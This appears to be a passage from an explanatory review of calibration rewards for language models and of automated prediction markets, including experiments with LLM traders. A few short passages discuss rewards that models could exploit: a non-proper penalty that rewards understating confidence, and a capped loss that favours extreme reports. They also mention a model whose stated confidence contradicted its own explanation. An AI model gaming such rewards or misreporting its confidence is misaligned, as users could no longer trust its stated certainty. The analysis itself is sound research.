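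Training can even leave a model stating a confidence that contradicts its own explanation. In some runs on the modified HotpotQA, including one with RLCR, average confidence stayed near 10% for hundreds of steps while accuracy improved. In one response, the model wrote that its answer came directly from a source, then stated a confidence of 10 out of 100. Tan and colleagues think it had misread the scale as running from 0 to 10. The problem mostly disappeared when they repeated the runs, and they excluded the faulty runs from their main results.

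Lee and Lee's own method adds a penalty that pushes reports downwards. The model states a confidence a in its answer and a second confidence r in its reasoning. The reward is RLCR's reward minus a multiple of (a − r)² if the answer is right, or of r² if it is wrong. On subjects outside the training data, this lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE from RLCR's 0.20 to 0.16, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy in mathematics.

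However, the combined reward is no longer proper. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the best choice is to report 40% for the answer and 20% for the reasoning. Since models tend to be overconfident on new subjects, a reward for understatement may improve their calibration there without making the reports more honest.

### From abstention to a scoring rule

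Another approach starts with the choice between answering and saying "I don't know". Adam Kalai and colleagues, in a paper that *Nature* published in 2026, proposed grading a model against a confidence threshold t. As Tan and colleagues describe the scheme, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). An answer with a probability p of being right therefore has an expected reward of

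p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is above t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with a 70% chance of being right expects to lose 0.2 points by answering, so it should abstain. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it adjusts its abstentions to the threshold in this way.

A single threshold reveals only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward equivalent to a threshold of 50%, then asked it to state its confidence as a percentage. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was 0.31, ten times that of the model trained with RLCR.

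In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried to teach the model all the thresholds directly. For each training question they drew t at random between 0 and 1, stated the scoring scheme in the prompt and rewarded the model accordingly. The model's abstentions barely responded to the stated threshold, and it abstained too often even when t was 0 and a wrong answer carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that random thresholds add to training. The size of the penalties may also have contributed. A wrong answer loses 99 points when t is 0.99, and the average penalty over all thresholds is infinite, so a model that hasn't learned to use the threshold does best to abstain.

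They then let the training program handle abstention. The model always answers and states a confidence q. The program counts the response as an abstention at every threshold above q and applies the reward for a right or wrong answer at every threshold below q. The final reward is the average over all thresholds. If the thresholds are uniformly distributed, the scheme as Kalai and colleagues defined it gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, which is the Brier-log hybrid.

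Wu and colleagues rescaled the rewards to lie between −1 and 1 before averaging them. Apart from a constant factor and an amount that doesn't depend on the response, the rescaled reward is 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. Answering is therefore like buying a ticket that costs t and pays 1 if the answer is right, and abstaining is like declining the ticket. Averaged over uniform thresholds, the rescaled rewards are exactly 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, the same as in RLCR.

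The two approaches are equivalent in general. Tan and colleagues proved that every reward meeting their conditions is a weighted average of abstention rewards, plus a fixed amount for right answers and another for wrong ones, where the amount for right answers is at least as large. A developer can choose the weights to match the thresholds that users care about. For example, Wu and colleagues tested a version that puts most of the weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, which gives a truncated log score.

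After training on mathematics problems with the RLCR reward, Qwen3-4B solved 39.5% of 100 very hard test problems, compared with 36.1% after training for correctness alone. A smoothed version of its calibration error was 0.18 with RLCR and 0.56 with correctness alone. The RLCR-trained model gave its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones 90% of the time. The much larger GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems but gave its right answers higher confidence only 71% of the time.

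Wu and colleagues then tested the model on obscure factual questions without training it further. It gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 70% of the time, compared with 56% for the original model. They conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects. But the model was still far too confident, with only about 6% of its answers correct and a calibration error of 0.46.

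They also had the model state a confidence for each step of a solution, although the training data marked only final answers as right or wrong. They first multiplied the confidences together to get a single number to score. Ten steps at 80% each give a combined confidence of about 11%. Because errors tend to occur together, that may be accurate for the whole solution even if 80% is much too high for each step. They then scored the lowest step confidence instead, which gives the model a reason to identify the weakest step. When GPT-5 judged which steps were correct, correct steps received higher confidence than incorrect ones 79% of the time under this method, compared with 74% under multiplication and 62% for the original model.

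## What the price in an automated market says about traders' beliefs

Someone who uses a scoring rule to consult ten forecasters gets ten reports, while a prediction market gives a single figure. Traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens, and observers read the share price as a probability. On an ordinary exchange every buyer needs a seller, so a market with few traders may reveal very little. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (Fortnow and Sami, 2012) gives an example from January 2012, when the best offers to buy and sell on the exchange Intrade put the chance that Sarah Palin would endorse Mitt Romney between 15.1% and 99.0%.

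An automated market maker avoids this problem. It is a program that always offers to trade and computes its prices from the number of shares it has sold so far, so even a single trader can move the price.

### Prices from a cost function

Suppose the program sells Yes shares, which pay $1 if the bill in parliament passes, and No shares, which pay $1 if it fails. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of Yes and No shares sold so far. A cost function C(n₁, n₂) sets the prices. A trader who buys shares pays the increase in C, and one who sells shares back receives the decrease.

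The price of a Yes share at any moment is the slope of C as n₁ increases, which is the cost per share of a very small order. Because C is convex, each Yes share costs slightly more than the one before. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2012) adds the condition that the prices of Yes and No always sum to $1. If they summed to less, a trader could buy one of each for a guaranteed profit.

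The most common cost function comes from the economist Robin Hanson. For two outcomes it is

C = b ln(e^(n₁/b) + e^(n₂/b)),

where b is a positive number that the organiser chooses. With more outcomes, the sum has one term for each. The price of a Yes share is then

q = e^(n₁/b) / (e^(n₁/b) + e^(n₂/b)),

and rearranging gives

ln(q/(1 − q)) = (n₁ − n₂)/b.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the price, which is 0 at 50 cents, positive above that and negative below. Each Yes share bought raises the log-odds by 1/b, so a larger b makes the price less sensitive to trades. With b at 100, one share moves the price by at most a quarter of a cent. The price starts at 50 cents if both counts start at zero, but the organiser can choose a different starting price by adding a constant to one of the counts, as in the version in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016).

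### Each trade as a scored forecast

Taking the logarithm of the price formula gives b ln q = n₁ − C. Suppose a trader buys Yes shares and moves the price from r to q. If the bill passes, she gains the number of shares she bought minus the increase in C, which equals

b ln q − b ln r.

If it fails, the same steps with the price of No give b ln(1 − q) − b ln(1 − r). In both cases she receives b times the difference between the log score of the new price and that of the old price. She can't change the old price, so she faces the same choice as a forecaster paid by the log score. Hanson called this a market scoring rule, and other proper scores produce markets in the same way.

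Each trader pays the score of the previous price and receives the score of the new one, so the intermediate scores cancel over a sequence of trades. The market maker's total loss is b times the improvement in log score from the starting price to the final price. If the right outcome's price starts at 50 cents and ends at almost $1, the loss approaches its maximum of b ln 2, or about $69 when b is 100. With N equally priced outcomes, the maximum is b ln N. A market maker must risk some loss to keep the price stable. Chen and Pennock proved that any market maker with a smooth, symmetric cost function must risk losing at least $50 to ensure that no share ever moves the price by more than a quarter of a cent.

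Suppose b is 100, the price is 50 cents, and a risk-neutral trader believes the bill has an 80% chance of passing. She buys Yes shares until the price reaches 80 cents. This raises the log-odds from 0 to ln 4, or 1.386, and takes about 139 shares. C rises from 100 ln 2 to 100 ln 5, so she pays about $92, an average of 66 cents per share. She gains $47 if the bill passes and loses $92 if it fails. Her expected gain is 0.8 × 139 − 92, or about $19.

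If she stopped at 70 cents, her expected gain would be $2.57 lower, which is 100 times the expected loss from the same misreport under the log score. Splitting the order into smaller ones would make no difference, because the increases in C add up to the same total. Devanur, Dudík and colleagues (2015), in *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets*, call this property path independence.

The price is now 80 cents, the same as her belief. But suppose another risk-neutral trader arrives who thinks the probability is 60%. He buys No shares until a Yes share costs 60 cents. Her belief then no longer affects the price, although an observer can still find it in the trading record. Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues (2014), in *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets*, conclude that a market of such traders doesn't meaningfully combine their beliefs, since the final price is the last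 trader's belief. Even that reading assumes that the last trader is risk-neutral, can afford the trade and doesn't revise that belief after seeing the price.

### Where a risk-averse trader stops

A risk-averse trader stops trading before the price reaches her belief. Suppose her utility for wealth w is −e^(−aw), where a larger a means more aversion to risk. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because her attitude to a given bet doesn't depend on how rich she is. With a at 0.01 per dollar, she would pay about $12 to avoid a coin flip on which she would win or lose $50.

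Since each trade is a scored forecast, the formula for a risk-averse forecaster's report still applies. The odds of her final price equal her believed odds multiplied by the value of extra money if the bill passes, relative to its value if it fails. If she buys x Yes shares, she ends up x dollars richer if the bill passes than if it fails, so this relative value is e^(−ax). Writing L for log-odds, p for her belief and q for the final price,

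L(q) = L(p) − ax.

The purchase also raises the log-odds of the price by x/b, so x = b(L(q) − L(r)), where r is the price she found. Substituting this gives

L(q) = L(r) + (L(p) − L(r))/(1 + ab).

She moves the price 1/(1 + ab) of the way to her belief, measured in log-odds. If a is 0.01 and b is 100, then ab is 1 and she moves it halfway. If the price starts at 50 cents and she believes 80%, the log-odds rise from 0 to half of ln 4, which is ln 2, and the price stops at about 67 cents. She buys 69 shares instead of 139 and gives up about $4 of expected profit in exchange for less risk.

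An observer who sees the price move from 50 to 67 cents can't tell what she believes without knowing a:

| Value of ab | Belief that would move the price from 50 to 67 cents |
|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 67% |
| 0.5 | 74% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 3 | 94% |

The price at which a trader stops also depends on the starting price. If it had been 20 cents, the trader with ab = 1 and a belief of 80% would have stopped at 50 cents.

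The organiser can reduce the distortion by choosing a smaller b. With b at 10, the trader would move the price from 50 to about 78 cents. But a smaller b also reduces the incentive, and even a risk-neutral trader with the same belief would expect to gain less than $2.

A trader's existing holdings affect her next trade in the same way as a change of belief. Abernethy and colleagues proved that a trader with this utility who holds x Yes shares behaves exactly like a trader who holds none and whose log-odds are lower by ax. After buying 69 Yes shares, the trader who believes Yes has an 80% chance behaves like a newcomer who believes it has a 67% chance. A researcher who infers a belief from trades must therefore account for the trader's earlier holdings.

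### The price as a blend

Suppose several such traders return to the market until none of them wants to trade again. Let trader i have belief pᵢ and risk aversion aᵢ. Each of them then satisfies L(q) = L(pᵢ) − aᵢxᵢ, and their holdings together account for the movement in the price. Solving for the final price gives

L(q) = [bL(r) + sum of L(pᵢ)/aᵢ] / [b + sum of 1/aᵢ].

In log-odds, the resulting price is a weighted average of the starting price and the traders' beliefs. Each belief is weighted by the trader's risk tolerance, 1/aᵢ. The starting price is weighted by b because, as Chen and Pennock explain, Hanson's market maker sets the same prices as a trader with risk tolerance b and a belief equal to the starting price, who accepts every order that leaves their expected utility unchanged.

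If one trader believes the probability is 80% and another believes it is 60%, each has a risk tolerance of $100, and b is 100 with a starting price of 50 cents, the market settles at 64.5 cents, which matches neither trader's belief. With ten traders who all believe 80%, it would settle at about 78 cents, because the starting price would make up only one eleventh of the average.

Abernethy and colleagues proved the result for a much larger class of markets, including those that forecast a quantity. They assume that traders' beliefs belong to an exponential family, a class of probability distributions with a common mathematical form. Examples are the normal distribution with a known variance and the exponential distribution, a standard model of waiting times. Each family has "natural parameters" that take the place of log-odds. If the cost function matches the family and traders have constant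 absolute risk aversion, the final state of the market is a weighted average of natural parameters.

The kind of average therefore depends on the question. Suppose a share pays $1 for each day until parliament votes, and a trader thinks the wait follows an exponential distribution with an average of 20 days. The natural parameter is minus one divided by the average wait. If the price starts at $10 and ab is 1, she moves it to $13.33, because the natural parameter moves to the average of minus one tenth and minus one twentieth. For a normally distributed quantity with a known variance, the same trader would move the price to $15, the midpoint of $10 and $20.

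The type of average also depends on traders' attitudes to risk. In *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022) confirmed that repeated trading under constant absolute risk aversion leads to a geometric mean of beliefs, equivalent to averaging log-odds. They also cite earlier work on traders with logarithmic utility who trade directly with one another, in which the price is an ordinary average of beliefs, weighted by wealth. Two such traders with equal wealth, who put an event's probability at 90% and 50%, would settle at 70 cents. If they instead had equal constant absolute risk aversion, and there were no market maker, they would settle at 75 cents.

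### Disagreement and private information

These blends treat each trader's belief as fixed while the price changes. That is reasonable if the traders have seen the same evidence and interpret it differently. One may give a party leader's promise of support a lot of weight while another gives it none, and neither has a reason to change their mind when the other trades. In this case "the market's belief" is only an average of the traders' beliefs, and that average can change when traders become more cautious, even if nobody's belief changes.

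If traders start from the same probabilities but hold different pieces of evidence, each trade gives the other traders evidence too. "The market's belief" can then mean the probability that follows from all the evidence together, even if no trader held that belief at the start.

Abernethy and colleagues give a model in which traders learn in this way. Suppose three risk-neutral traders each have a record of ten different bills similar to the current one, of which 8, 6 and 9 passed, respectively. The price starts at 50 cents, which everyone treats as equivalent to a record of ten more bills, five of which passed. The first trader averages 50% and 80% and moves the price to 65 cents. The second knows that this price represents two samples of ten, so he gives it twice the weight of his own 60% and moves it to 63 cents. The third moves it to 70 cents, the average of 50%, 80%, 60% and 90%. The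 final price is still the last trader's belief, but her belief includes the others' evidence. To let traders weight the price correctly, Abernethy and colleagues suggest that the market publish the number of trades so far.

Pooling can also fail when everyone reasons perfectly. Suppose a share pays $1 if two fair coins match, and two traders have each seen a different coin. Each still thinks a match is 50% likely, so neither trades at 50 cents, even though together they know whether the coins match. The economist Michael Ostrovsky called a security separable if traders can't get stuck in this way, and proved in 2012 that the price of a separable security ends up reflecting all the traders' information in every equilibrium of a market scoring rule. This holds even if traders plan several trades ahead.

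The market maker's subsidy also helps. In an unsubsidised market, one trader's gain is another's loss, so if someone offers to sell at 60 cents, a rational buyer should ask what the seller knows. Economists have shown that this suspicion can stop trade altogether. Chen and Pennock point out that a market maker that expects to lose money removes this obstacle, because informed traders can all expect to gain.

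### Language models as traders

Pooling therefore requires traders to work out what others know from their trades. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. Three models took turns in a logarithmic market with b set to 100. Each started with £1,000 and traded one to three times. They traded on whether a company's profits would pass a threshold, which depended on three yes-or-no signals, each equally likely to be yes or no. The prompts showed how various orders would move the price and told each model to maximise its expected payoff given its belief. Because that instruction prescribes risk neutrality, the experiment mainly tests inference.

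In the easy version, three traders each see one signal, and Yes shares pay if at least two signals are yes. In this example, all three are yes. The first trader sees a yes, puts the chance of a payout at 75% and moves the price to 75 cents. The price would have gone to 25 cents if the signal had been no, so the second trader can infer the first signal. The second trader also sees a yes, so is certain that Yes shares will pay and moves the price to almost $1.

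The medium and hard versions pay only if all three signals are yes. In the medium version, the last trader's own signal is no, which is enough to rule out a payout. In the hard version, all three signals are yes, and the last trader has to infer the other two.

The hardest version is based on a well-known logic puzzle. Each trader sees the other two signals but not their own, and Yes shares pay only if exactly two signals are yes. Again, all three are:

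1. The first trader sees two yes signals and sets the price at 50 cents. Two no signals would have made a payout impossible, so this price reveals that at least one of the second and third signals is yes.
2. The second trader sees that the first and third signals are yes and leaves the price at 50 cents. If the third had been no, the second would have had to be yes, and this trader would have known the answer.
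3. The third trader can therefore infer that the third signal is yes. With three yes signals, the shares are worthless, and the price should fall to almost zero.

In January 2026, Galanis ran 3,500 of these markets with eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In the first half, the median market gave the right outcome a probability of almost 1 in the two easier versions, 0.73 in the hard one and 0.5 in the hardest. In April, another 576 markets used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the final price was within 10 pence of the true value. The January column covers only the four teams with the best general benchmark scores.

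| Version | Best January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Hardest | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the hardest version, the April models usually avoided confident mistakes without finding the answer. Across all the January teams, 30.3% of these markets ended within 10 pence of the wrong value and 37.6% ended close to 50 pence. For the April teams, the figures were 10.4% and 66.0%. A final price of 50 pence may still be an honest report, because a trader who can't work out what the earlier trades imply has no better estimate than 50%. In that case, the market elicits the trader's belief correctly but fails to pool the information.

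In the first half of the January markets, traders lost an average of £46, whereas pooling all their information would have earned them £25. Their combined profit depends only on the starting price, the final price and the outcome, so on average their trading made the price a worse forecast under the log score. Letting them post public comments didn't improve the prices, even though truthfully sharing their signals would have revealed the answer. Starting the price at 30, 50 or 70 pence had no clear effect on average, but Galanis calculates that the experiment couldn't have detected an effect on the average error.

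Even if models can learn from one another's trades, they may have little to learn. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, ran logarithmic markets on questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The traders were copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Copies tended to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.70 between their errors. For N forecasters with an error correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

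N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which is about 1.4 for ten copies and hardly higher for a thousand. Markets with 5 to 40 copies were right 66.0% to 69.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy on its own. A trader who treated each earlier trade as independent evidence, as in the example of the three records, would become far too confident in such a market.

Training on comparisons between preferred and rejected answers appears to be one cause of correlated errors. It raised the error correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one 8-billion-parameter model, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter version. Between models from different families, the correlation was only 0.40. At that level, ten forecasters provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

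The prices in this experiment are also hard to read as beliefs, because the models didn't choose their trades. Each model stated a confidence, and a program bought shares in the model's preferred answer if the confidence was above the price. The program spent a fraction of the model's money equal to the gap between the two. With $100 and a stated confidence of 95%, a model facing a price of 50 cents would spend $45 and move the price to 68 cents. If it had built up $600 on earlier questions, it would move the price to 97 cents, beyond its stated confidence.

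When models do choose their trades, they differ in how strongly they respond to a price they consider wrong. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market for a single asset and gradually replaced traders who acted at random with language models. For each of the three models tested, the price followed the asset's true value more closely as the share of language models rose. How strongly each model traded on a gap it perceived between price and value explained which one kept the price closest to the true value. The strength of this response has a similar role to the fraction 1/(1 + ab), but it could reflect a model's trading habits as much as its attitude to risk.

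Without an automated market maker, the price depends even more on how models trade. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated classic experiments in which buyers and sellers post their own offers, with LLMs as the traders. Prices approached the level that balances supply and demand either more slowly than with human traders or not at all. Trading decisions also varied widely between model families.

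Some models may barely trade at all. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) used prompts to give language-model traders different degrees of risk tolerance. In pilot runs, low-tolerance traders put most or all of their money into investments outside the prediction market. The experiment excluded them and used five high-tolerance and five medium-tolerance traders. A trader with almost no risk tolerance has almost no weight in the formula for a blended price, so the price reveals very little about that trader's beliefs.

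## How budgets and the order of trading shape a market price

Even a trader who doesn't mind risk may run out of money before she moves the price to match her belief. In the logarithmic market with b at 100, the trader who believed 80% needed about $92 to move the price of a Yes share from 50 to 80 cents. If she has only $50, she can move it to about 70 cents.

### How far a budget goes

When a trader buys Yes shares, the most she can lose is what she pays for them. Moving the price from r to q costs b ln((1 − r)/(1 − q)), so a budget of B takes her to a price q that satisfies

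1 − q = (1 − r) × e^(−B/b).

With $50, this is 0.5 × 0.607, or about 0.30. A trader with the same budget who believed the probability was 75% or 99% would stop at the same price, so if a trader spends everything, the price is only a lower limit on her belief. If a risk-neutral trader stops at 65 cents with money left over, her belief is 65%. An observer has to know how much money she had to tell these cases apart.

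The same budget moves some prices much further than others. If a Yes share costs 90 cents, $50 can raise the price to about 94 cents or lower it to about 55 cents. Traders with little money can therefore move an extreme price toward 50 cents much more easily than they can make it more extreme.

With two outcomes, a trader on a budget still moves the price towards her belief. Fortnow and Sami point out that each step in that direction increases both her expected profit and the amount she could lose, so she goes as far as her budget allows.

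### Three or more outcomes

With more than two outcomes, a trader with a small budget can move a price away from her belief. Suppose the bill can pass unchanged, pass with amendments or fail, and a share in each outcome costs 33.3 cents. A trader thinks the probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%. To her, the first two shares are too cheap, but the first is the better bargain. She expects each dollar spent on it to return $1.50, compared with $1.20 for the second.

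If she has only $8, she spends it all on the first share. The prices must sum to $1, so this purchase lowers the other two:

| | Unchanged | Amended | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting price | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Her belief | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Price after spending $8 | 38.5 | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| Price after spending $29 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| Price after spending $120 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The $8 trade makes amendments look less likely, although she thinks the market already underrates them. After that trade, the first two shares offer the same return per dollar, and with more money she would buy both. She needs about $29 just to bring the second share's price back to where it started.

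Fortnow and Sami proved that, with three or more outcomes, changing the scoring rule can't solve this problem: under any smooth rule that meets a mild technical condition, prices won't always move in a straight line towards the trader's belief. Their proof considers final prices at which the trader could lose her whole budget in exactly one outcome. She can still adjust the prices so that this loss stays the same while her payment rises in one of the other two outcomes and falls in the other. The final prices are best for her only if the ratio of her probabilities for those two outcomes matches the rate at which she can exchange one payment for the other, which depends only on the rule and the final prices. But if prices always moved straight towards beliefs, traders with different ratios could reach the same final prices from different starting points, and at least one of them would have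 done better to choose other prices.

They also showed that a whole region of beliefs can lead to the same trade, even when everyone knows the trader's budget. In the example, someone with $8 who believed either 50%, 10% and 40% or 90%, 5% and 5% would make exactly the same purchase. Later traders therefore can't work out what she knows.

In Fortnow and Sami's solution, each trader deposits her budget and reports her belief. The new forecast is always a weighted average of the old forecast and her report, and she does best by stating both her budget and her belief truthfully. For example, if her deposit gave her report a weight of one quarter, the forecast would move to 37.5%, 35% and 27.5%, from which anyone could calculate her belief.

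### Combining small budgets

Several traders who share a belief can together move the price further than one of them could afford to. In a two-outcome logarithmic market with price q and liquidity parameter b, spending a budget B multiplies 1 − q by e^(−B/b), so successive budgets add up. If two traders each believe the outcome is 90% likely and have $50 each, the first moves the price from 50 to 70 cents and the second moves it to 82 cents. One trader with the same belief and $100 would also move it to 82 cents.

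Devanur and colleagues call a market "budget additive" if traders with the same belief always have the same effect as one trader with their combined money. They proved that any cost-function market on a single yes-or-no question is budget additive, and so are logarithmic markets with one share for each of several exclusive outcomes. The property also holds for any collection of such questions with separate prices, which they describe as the industry standard.

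Splitting a budget among traders with the same beliefs can change the final prices when one outcome determines the payoffs of several kinds of share. Devanur and colleagues give an example with two kinds of share. In the three possible outcomes, the first share pays $0, $1.80 and $6, and the second pays $0, $0 and $4.20. The cost function is quadratic, so each price equals the number of shares sold. The prices start at $2.70 and $0.90, and every trader expects the shares to pay $2.70 and $1.80 on average. A single trader with $1.215 can bring the prices to these values. Three traders with the same total budget, split into $0.09, $0.56 and $0.565, leave them at about $2.56 and $1.71.

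The three traders don't use their money efficiently because their risks differ. The first would gain $0.45 in the outcome where the other two would lose everything, but the others can't borrow against that gain. Together, the three would lose only $0.93 in the worst outcome. A single trader could offset these gains and losses and afford a larger trade.

When budgets do add up, an organiser needs to consider only the total when choosing b. Traders with $500 between them can move the price from 50 to 99 cents only if b is at most about 128. But additive budgets also mean that ten copies of one language model move the price as far as a single copy with ten times the money, even though the ten copies may have no more information than the one.

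Over time, the limits on single trades may matter less. *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (2025) simulated a related type of market in which a sequence of traders had the same belief and limited budgets. The price reached their belief from every starting point tested, and it did so faster when their budgets were larger.

### What counts as a budget for an AI trader

An AI trader may have a literal bankroll. In Galanis's experiment with language-model traders, each model had £1,000, enough to move a price from 50 pence to above 99.99, so money hardly limited a trader's first order. The bankroll could still have affected the size of trades, because the example orders in the prompt included a quarter of the largest number of shares the model could buy. From 50 pence, that order moves the price to about 94 pence. If a model picks one of the examples without working out its own order, a larger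 bankroll leads to larger trades.

In training, a limit on the reward acts as a budget, and its effect depends on what the developer limits. Clipping the reported probability before scoring it, as *Rewarding Doubt* does with stated confidence, works much like a budget, because a report at the limit could reflect any belief beyond it.

Capping the loss, unlike imposing a real budget, would make training favour extreme prices. Suppose the training reward is the profit from a trade, but any loss above $50 counts as $50. A trader that believes a bill has a 60% chance of passing finds a price of 50 cents. Moving the price to 60 cents gives it an expected reward of $2. If it moves the price to 99 cents instead, it gains $68 if the bill passes and its loss counts as only $50 if the bill fails, for an expected reward of $21. A real budget would have ruled out that trade, but the cap allows it and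 removes most of the penalty.

### Why the order of trades matters

The price a group of traders eventually reaches can depend on who trades first, even though moving the market from one state to another costs the same in total by any sequence of trades.

Suppose an optimist puts the probability of an event at 80% and a sceptic puts it at 40%. Both have constant absolute risk aversion with ab equal to 1, so each trader's first trade moves the price halfway to their belief in log-odds. If each trades once, starting from 50 cents, the price ends at 54 cents when the optimist goes first and 64 cents when the sceptic does. The last trader has more influence because no later trade partly reverses theirs.

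If they keep taking turns, the difference disappears:

| Trades so far | Price if the optimist starts | Price if the sceptic starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 | 44.9 |
| 2 | 53.6 | 64.4 |
| 3 | 60.3 | 54.8 |
| 4 | 57.0 | 59.7 |
| 5 | 58.7 | 57.3 |
| 6 | 57.8 | 58.5 |
| Limit | 58.1 | 58.1 |

In log-odds, the limit is the average of the starting price and the two beliefs. The optimist ends up with the same 106 Yes shares either way, but she pays about $61.50 for them if she trades first and $58.70 if she trades second, because the sceptic has already lowered the price. The order therefore affects how much money each trader has at the end, but with this kind of risk aversion, having more or less money doesn't change their bets.

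### When starting wealth affects the limit

Yu and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, repeated trading converges to a point where no trader could be made better off without making another worse off. They assume that traders are risk-averse, keep the same beliefs, return to the market repeatedly, and consider only the current trade. Welfare here is judged by the traders' own beliefs, so the result doesn't mean that the price is accurate.

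Under constant absolute risk aversion, the limiting price doesn't depend on the order of trading or on the traders' initial wealth. Both matter under constant relative risk aversion, where a trader is willing to risk the same fraction of her wealth however much she has. Square-root utility is an example. Yu and colleagues simulated two such traders in a market with three outcomes. Trader 1 gave the first outcome a 20% chance and trader 2 gave it 60%. These were the final prices of a share in that outcome, in cents:

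| Starting wealth (trader 1, trader 2) | Square-root utility, 1 first | Square-root utility, 2 first | Less risk-averse, 1 first | Less risk-averse, 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 40.44 | 40.45 | 39.59 | 40.04 |
| 8, 12 | 44.36 | 44.40 | 44.49 | 48.00 |
| 12, 8 | 36.24 | 36.21 | 34.63 | 37.76 |

When the two traders have square-root utility, moving a fifth of one trader's wealth to the other changes the price by about four cents, because richer traders make larger bets. The order of trading has almost no effect in that case, but it changes the price by more than three cents when the traders are less risk-averse and start with unequal wealth. The order matters because early trades change how much each trader would have in each outcome, and so how much they are willing to bet.

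Yu and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the market price that weights each trader's belief in proportion to starting wealth. The quantity being averaged depends on the traders' risk aversion. For square-root utility, the formula averages the squares of the beliefs and then takes the square root. They also showed that the effect of trading order vanishes as the number of traders grows, provided that the traders' beliefs and wealth are independent draws from the same distribution and each trader is equally likely to go next. A large, varied crowd therefore gives a more stable price than two or three traders in a fixed order.

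The timing of news can have a similar effect. In another simulation, Yu and colleagues changed both traders' beliefs either early or after the price had nearly settled. The final beliefs were the same in both cases, but the final prices differed because the traders had built up different holdings by the time of the later change.

With risk-neutral traders, the price doesn't settle unless something stops them. The optimist moves it to 80 cents, the sceptic moves it back to 40, and so on. Limited budgets can stop this. Each move from 40 to 80 cents puts $110 of the optimist's money at risk, while each move back puts only $69 of the sceptic's at risk. If they start with $300 each, the optimist runs out of money first and the price stays at 40 cents. The final price matches the sceptic's belief only because the sceptic's money lasted longer.

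Some evidence from real markets suggests that earlier trades can affect later prices. Galanis cites a field experiment by Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi, who made random trades in 817 prediction markets with human traders and could still detect the effect on prices 60 days later. In Galanis's own experiment, the order of trading affected profits. The models that traded first and second lost an estimated £58 and £100 on average, while those that traded third gained £20. In theory, all three should have made a profit, with the third earning the most.

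### Gaining from a misleading trade

So far, each trader has considered only the current trade. Economists call such traders myopic. *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) explains that a strictly proper rule leads them to report their current belief every time. A trader who expects to trade again also has to consider how her first trade affects what others do, and therefore the price she finds when she returns.

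Suppose the bill will pass only if two party leaders both support it. Each has a 50% chance of supporting it, independently of the other. Alice knows the first leader's decision and Bob knows the second's. Both traders are risk-neutral. A Yes share initially costs 25 cents, and b is 100. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again.

If Alice trades honestly at once, she moves the price to 50 cents when her leader supports the bill and to almost zero when her leader doesn't. This earns her about $22 on average. Bob then knows both decisions and earns $35 by moving the price to its final value. If Alice waits, their positions are reversed. Bob trades honestly, Alice learns his leader's decision from the price, and she earns the $35.

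Alice may do even better by misleading Bob. Suppose she knows that her leader opposes the bill, so it can't pass. An honest trade would earn her $29. Instead, she spends $41 on Yes shares, which raises the price to 50 cents, as if her leader supported the bill. If Bob's leader is opposed, Bob moves the price to zero and she loses the $41. But if Bob's leader is in favour and Bob trusts the price, he concludes that the bill will pass and moves the price to, say, 99 cents. Alice then sells until the price is almost zero, which earns her about $460. Her average profit is $190.

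Bob would be foolish to keep trusting Alice, so she can't deceive him this way indefinitely. But simple honesty isn't stable either, because if Bob expects Alice to be honest, she gains by deceiving him. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) describes an equilibrium for this kind of situation in which Alice reveals nothing until her second trade.

Alice's last trade is still honest. Chen and Waggoner (2017) point out in *Informational Substitutes* that at her final opportunity, a trader can no longer change what she made earlier or profit from misleading anyone, so the proper scoring rule gives her the usual incentive to report her belief. To infer a risk-neutral trader's belief from a market with repeated trading, we should therefore rely mainly on her last trade.

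That advice assumes she can afford the last trade. If Alice had started with only $50, she could still have carried out the deception, but even after selling her Yes shares she could have lowered the price only to about 30 cents. The price would still have partly reflected Bob's mistaken belief, even though Alice knew the bill couldn't pass.

### When traders reveal what they know early

Whether a trader profits from waiting depends on how the traders' information is related. Chen and Waggoner call two pieces of information substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes for predicting rain. Temperature and dew point are complements because together they indicate how humid the air is.

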